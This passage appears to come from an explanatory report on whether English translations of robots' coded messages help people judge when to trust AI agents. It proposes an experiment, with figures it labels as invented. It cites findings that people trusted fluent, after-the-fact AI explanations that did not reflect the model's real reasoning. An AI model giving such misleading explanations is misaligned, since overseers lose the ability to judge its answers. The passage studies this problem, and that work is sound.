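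People's sense that they understood the model was a poor guide. They most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, although another model had written that argument afterwards. When they found the real reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites earlier research in which people also took explanations as a general sign of competence. When the system was wrong, they did best in the conditions they trusted least.

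These studies tested explanations written for people, not messages between agents. Translated messages could have a similar effect, since they also pair fluent text with a decision that the reader may not be able to check.

### An experiment on trust itself

Researchers could test the trust claim directly by showing people different versions of the agents' messages. Suppose participants repeatedly decide whether to send the rescue robots into the next part of a building. They gain money if the search succeeds and lose money if a robot crashes. Before each decision, they see a partial map and the robots' recent messages. One group sees the raw symbols, a second sees correct English translations, and a third sees English translations that swap the symbols' meanings. The robots, the buildings and the number of messages are the same for all three groups.

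Some searches use a good pair of robots, and others use a faulty pair that often signals K for blocked cells. Participants don't know which pair they have, and they learn the results only at the end, so they can't judge the robots by their record. The experimenter also changes the raw symbols between searches so that the first group can't learn the code.

The following invented figures show how often participants might send in each pair:

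| Messages | If people use the content: good pair / faulty pair | If fluent text merely persuades: good pair / faulty pair |
|---|---|---|
| Raw symbols | 55% / 55% | 55% / 55% |
| Correct English | 80% / 25% | 75% / 75% |
| Misleading English | 20% / 40% | 75% / 75% |

People who compare the correct translations with the map should notice the faulty pair's mistakes and send it in less often. With the misleading translations, the good pair would seem to call clear cells blocked, so people who check the map should hold it back. If people instead trust the robots just because the messages are in English, they will rely more on both pairs with either set of translations, and that trust would be unwarranted.

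Some searches should also include a danger that the messages don't reveal, such as glass. If people send the robots into glass more often when they read correct translations than when they see raw symbols, the translations have made them overconfident about that danger. These searches would test the fifth premise as well as the effect of readability.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. With 60 people per group, each making 16 decisions, Mishra and colleagues could reliably detect only differences in accuracy of about 6 percentage points or more between two groups. They would need more people or more decisions to get separate results for good pairs, faulty pairs and glass.

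A fourth group could see only the robots' results in earlier tests, such as "92 successes in 100 similar buildings", and no messages. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question whether people perceive agents' reliability accurately, and proposes studying whether measured reliability helps people calibrate their trust better than an agent's own statements of confidence. If this group were as good at relying on the good pairs and not the faulty ones as the group with correct translations, a test record might be as useful to the operator as the translations.
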